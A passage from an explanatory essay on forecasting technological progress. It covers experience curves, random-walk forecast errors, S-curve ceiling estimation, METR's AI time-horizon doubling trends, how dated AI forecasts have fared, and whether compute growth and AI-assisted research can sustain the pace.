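The two rules performed so similarly because production usually grew exponentially too. If *x* grows as e^(*gt*), Moore's law turns into Wright's law with *w* = *m*/*g*. For example, if production doubles every year and cost falls by 18 per cent a year, cost also falls by 18 per cent with each doubling of production, so nobody can tell from the data which rule is at work. When one rule gives a large error, the other usually errs in the same direction and by a similar amount, according to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017). The rules would give different forecasts if production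 stopped growing, but that had happened to few technologies in these records.

### How errors grow with time

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress*, worked out how large the errors should be. They treated the logarithm of cost, *y*, as a random walk with drift:

*y*_t = *y*_(t−1) + *μ* + *n*_t

Each year *y* changes by an average amount *μ*, plus a random shock *n* with a standard deviation of *K*. Costs do not return to a fixed trend line after a bad year, because the next year starts from wherever the last one ended. To forecast *τ* years ahead, one takes the latest cost and adds *τ* times the average yearly change over the past *m* years. The expected squared error is then roughly

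*K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The *τ* term comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The *τ*²/*m* term comes from misjudging the average change, an error that repeats every year. With five years of data and a ten-year forecast, misjudging the trend contributes twice as much as future shocks do.

Solar modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. Over 33 years of data, the logarithm of the price changed by an average of *μ* = −0.10 a year, with a standard deviation of *K* = 0.15. The forecast for 2030 looks *τ* = 17 years ahead, so its central estimate is 0.82 × e^(−1.7), or about $0.15. The expected squared error in the log price is 0.15² × (17 + 17²/33), or 0.58, which gives a typical error of 0.76. Good and bad years tend to come in runs, and correcting for this raises the typical error to 1.03, equivalent to a factor of 2.8 in the price. The 2030 price therefore has about a two-thirds chance of being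 between $0.05 and $0.42, and about a 5 per cent chance of being no lower than in 2013.

Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from six years of past costs. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for runs of good and bad years, the errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts. Without that correction, the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Forecasts improved as they used more past data, up to at least 16 years. For forecasts more than 11 years ahead, there was some evidence that progress was slower than predicted.

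These results probably make progress look more predictable than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement over their whole record, such as nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to leave out. But relying on experts would not necessarily have been safer, since for several decades their forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

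### Why early data cannot show the ceiling

Costs can fall for a long time, but adoption has to level off somewhere, and early data say almost nothing about where. Long before the midpoint of a logistic curve, the formula for the share of adopters reduces to

*S*(*t*) ≈ *L*e^(−*kt*₀) × e^(*kt*)

We can estimate the growth rate *k* and the product *L*e^(−*kt*₀) from early data on a logistic curve, but not the ceiling *L* or the midpoint *t*₀ separately. If *k* is 0.3 a year, a curve with twice the ceiling and a midpoint 2.3 years later looks almost the same at first.

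In an Oxford doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) simulated thousands of curves with a known ceiling and fitted each one using only its early part. When the data stopped at 5 per cent of the ceiling, the median estimate was about 40 per cent of the true ceiling. Estimates stayed too low until the data covered 30 to 40 per cent of the curve. A more common fitting method had a better median, about 70 per cent of the true ceiling, but the middle half of its estimates ranged from a fifth of the true ceiling to 20 times it. Estimates of the growth rate were roughly right from early on.

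Generative AI is probably in this uncertain range worldwide. In the second quarter of 2026, 18.8 per cent of working-age people used it. If more than half eventually do, adoption was then at less than 40 per cent of its final level, and a ceiling fitted to the data up to that point would probably be too low.

The forecast also depends on the shape of the curve. A logistic curve fitted in 2000 would have missed the internet's long slowdown in American homes. With three co-authors, Wagenvoort looked for a better shape in 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. They settled on

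*S*(*t*) = *L* / (1 + e^(−*βk*(*t* − *t*₀)))^(1/*β*)

with *β* equal to 2/3. (If *β* is 1, this is the logistic curve.) Growth now peaks a little before the halfway mark, and the slowdown lasts longer than the take-off. The 10-to-90 time is about 5.9/*k*, instead of 4.4/*k* for a logistic curve with the same early growth. A technology whose users double every year at the start would therefore take about eight and a half years to go from 10 to 90 per cent, rather than a little over six.

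This one shape accounted for 93 per cent of the variation among the 120 technologies, but each technology had its own fitted ceiling, growth rate and midpoint, which made a close fit easier to get. The forecasts are stronger evidence. When based on data from only the first 5 per cent of a curve, the median forecast was typically within a factor of two of the actual level, even decades ahead. However, the researchers also used the growth rates of other technologies to make these forecasts, and they chose the shape after seeing all 120 complete curves.

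Even so, the study's forecasts for young technologies are very wide. Its forecast for solar power supply in 2050 ranges from 13 to 470 trillion kilowatt-hours a year, a 36-fold difference, because solar's growth is still almost exponential. The study also covers only technologies that had reached at least 80 per cent of their estimated ceiling, which leaves out those that failed early.

### Two years ahead on METR's trend

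METR's series for AI time horizons is much shorter than most of these records, and the choice of starting year changes the forecast enormously. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. This table extends that to February 2028 at the three doubling times METR published:

| Doubling time | Models it is based on | Growth in two years | Horizon in February 2028 | In 40-hour weeks |
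|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | Since 2019 | 13-fold | 160 hours | 4 |
| 131 days | Since 2023 | 48-fold | 570 hours | 14 |
| 89 days | Since 2024 | 295-fold | 3,500 hours | 88 |

At the slowest rate, AI could do about half of the software tasks that take a person a month, and at the fastest, about half of those that take nearly two years. This 22-fold gap is larger than the uncertainty about the starting point, which METR put at between 5 and 66 hours.

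In Farmer and Lafond's tests, forecasts based on more years of data had smaller errors, which supports using the longer record. The false claim that internet traffic doubled every hundred days also came from extending a short burst of growth. But recent AI results support using the shorter record. A forecaster who started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon in February 2025 and used the 196-day doubling time would have expected a horizon of 3.6 hours a year later. The actual estimate was 12 hours, more than three times as long, and even the bottom of its range was above the forecast. If the trend did change in 2024, data from before then are misleading.

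Farmer and Lafond also found that faster-improving technologies were less predictable, with *K* about 0.02 plus three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. If that held for time horizons, even the 196-day forecast would typically be off by a factor of five in either direction after two years. This is only a rough guide, because they studied costs, and none of their technologies improved as fast as time horizons have.

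### How dated forecasts about AI have fared

Many forecasters have also predicted what AI would do by particular dates, and some of these predictions are now old enough to check. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and people with good forecasting records. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the panel expected AI to have more impact than it had predicted nine months earlier. This suggests that events had moved faster than the panel expected, though a revised forecast is weaker evidence than one checked against what happened.

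*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred that year. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to far surpassing humans during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment by the AI Futures Project, found that progress on quantitative measures had been about 65 per cent as fast as predicted. The LessWrong version gives a range of 58 to 66 per cent, depending on how one combines the categories. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75 per cent or a median of 84, though the project considers this a worse indicator. If progress continued at 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the events the scenario set in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

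The authors graded their own work, but they had little reason to make it look worse than it was. The shortfall was partly because they had overestimated how much AI was speeding up programmers in early 2025. AI Futures Project explains that METR had not yet published its study, which found that AI slowed programmers down. But AI companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario, as one of the graders noted in a reply on Second Thoughts.

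Other records are harder to interpret. The State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Whether 48 per cent is a good hit rate depends on how bold the predictions were, and the figure does not show whether progress was faster or slower than expected. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a well-known 2024 essay that forecast human-level AI by 2027. It rates three of the main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong and four as still undecided. The wrong prediction, that open models would fade, has little to do with the speed of progress.

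### Will the pace hold?

The main argument for a slowdown is that AI's inputs cannot keep growing as fast as they have. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, mostly because companies spent more. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* forecasts slower growth in both training compute and the human workforce.

Limits on chips and power also suggest that training runs cannot keep growing fivefold a year for long. By Epoch AI's count, the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, training runs that grow fivefold a year would nearly double their share of it each year, and one that used 5 per cent of the world's capacity would need all of it in under five years. Electricity could run short sooner. If computation per watt improves by 30 per cent a year, as computation per dollar does, fivefold growth in compute requires nearly four times as much power each year.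 A developer using 100 megawatts for training would need about 1,500 two years later.

Rising spending, better algorithms and cheaper hardware together multiply the effective compute behind leading models by about 15 a year. If spending stopped growing, the figure would be about 4, which is half as many doublings a year. If time horizons follow effective compute, this rough calculation implies that their doubling time would rise from 131 days to about 260.

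Spending at the leading AI companies is still growing three- or fourfold a year, so the data cannot show how much of the progress would continue if the inputs stopped growing. The data behind Moore's and Wright's laws have the same limitation. The closest thing to a measured slowdown is that Zhu's capability-adjusted price of AI stopped falling in the first half of 2026, but half a year is too short to establish a trend.

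The argument for a speed-up is that AI can increasingly do AI research, so better models help produce still better ones. Experts disagree about how much difference this would make. *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (METR, 2025) describes a pilot survey that METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran with 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 forecasters with strong track records, partly to find out where they disagreed most. One reason to doubt a speed-up is that researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a shortage of chips would hold back AI systems doing research as well as human researchers.

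Measurements of the effect so far vary widely. Users' own estimates of how much Claude Opus 4.6 sped up their work ranged from 30 to 700 per cent, according to a commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog. Anthropic's internal capability index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, while OpenAI's has recently grown only about 17 per cent faster than the public index.

Algorithms would have to improve about 11-fold a year, instead of threefold, to make up for an end to growth in spending. That means research would have to go about 2.2 times as fast. If the whole acceleration at Anthropic came from better algorithms, its research is already going about three times as fast, which would be enough. The same calculation for OpenAI gives about 1.4 times, which would not be enough. Anthropic's figure is probably too high, because the company was also catching up with its rivals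 and its spending was growing quickly.
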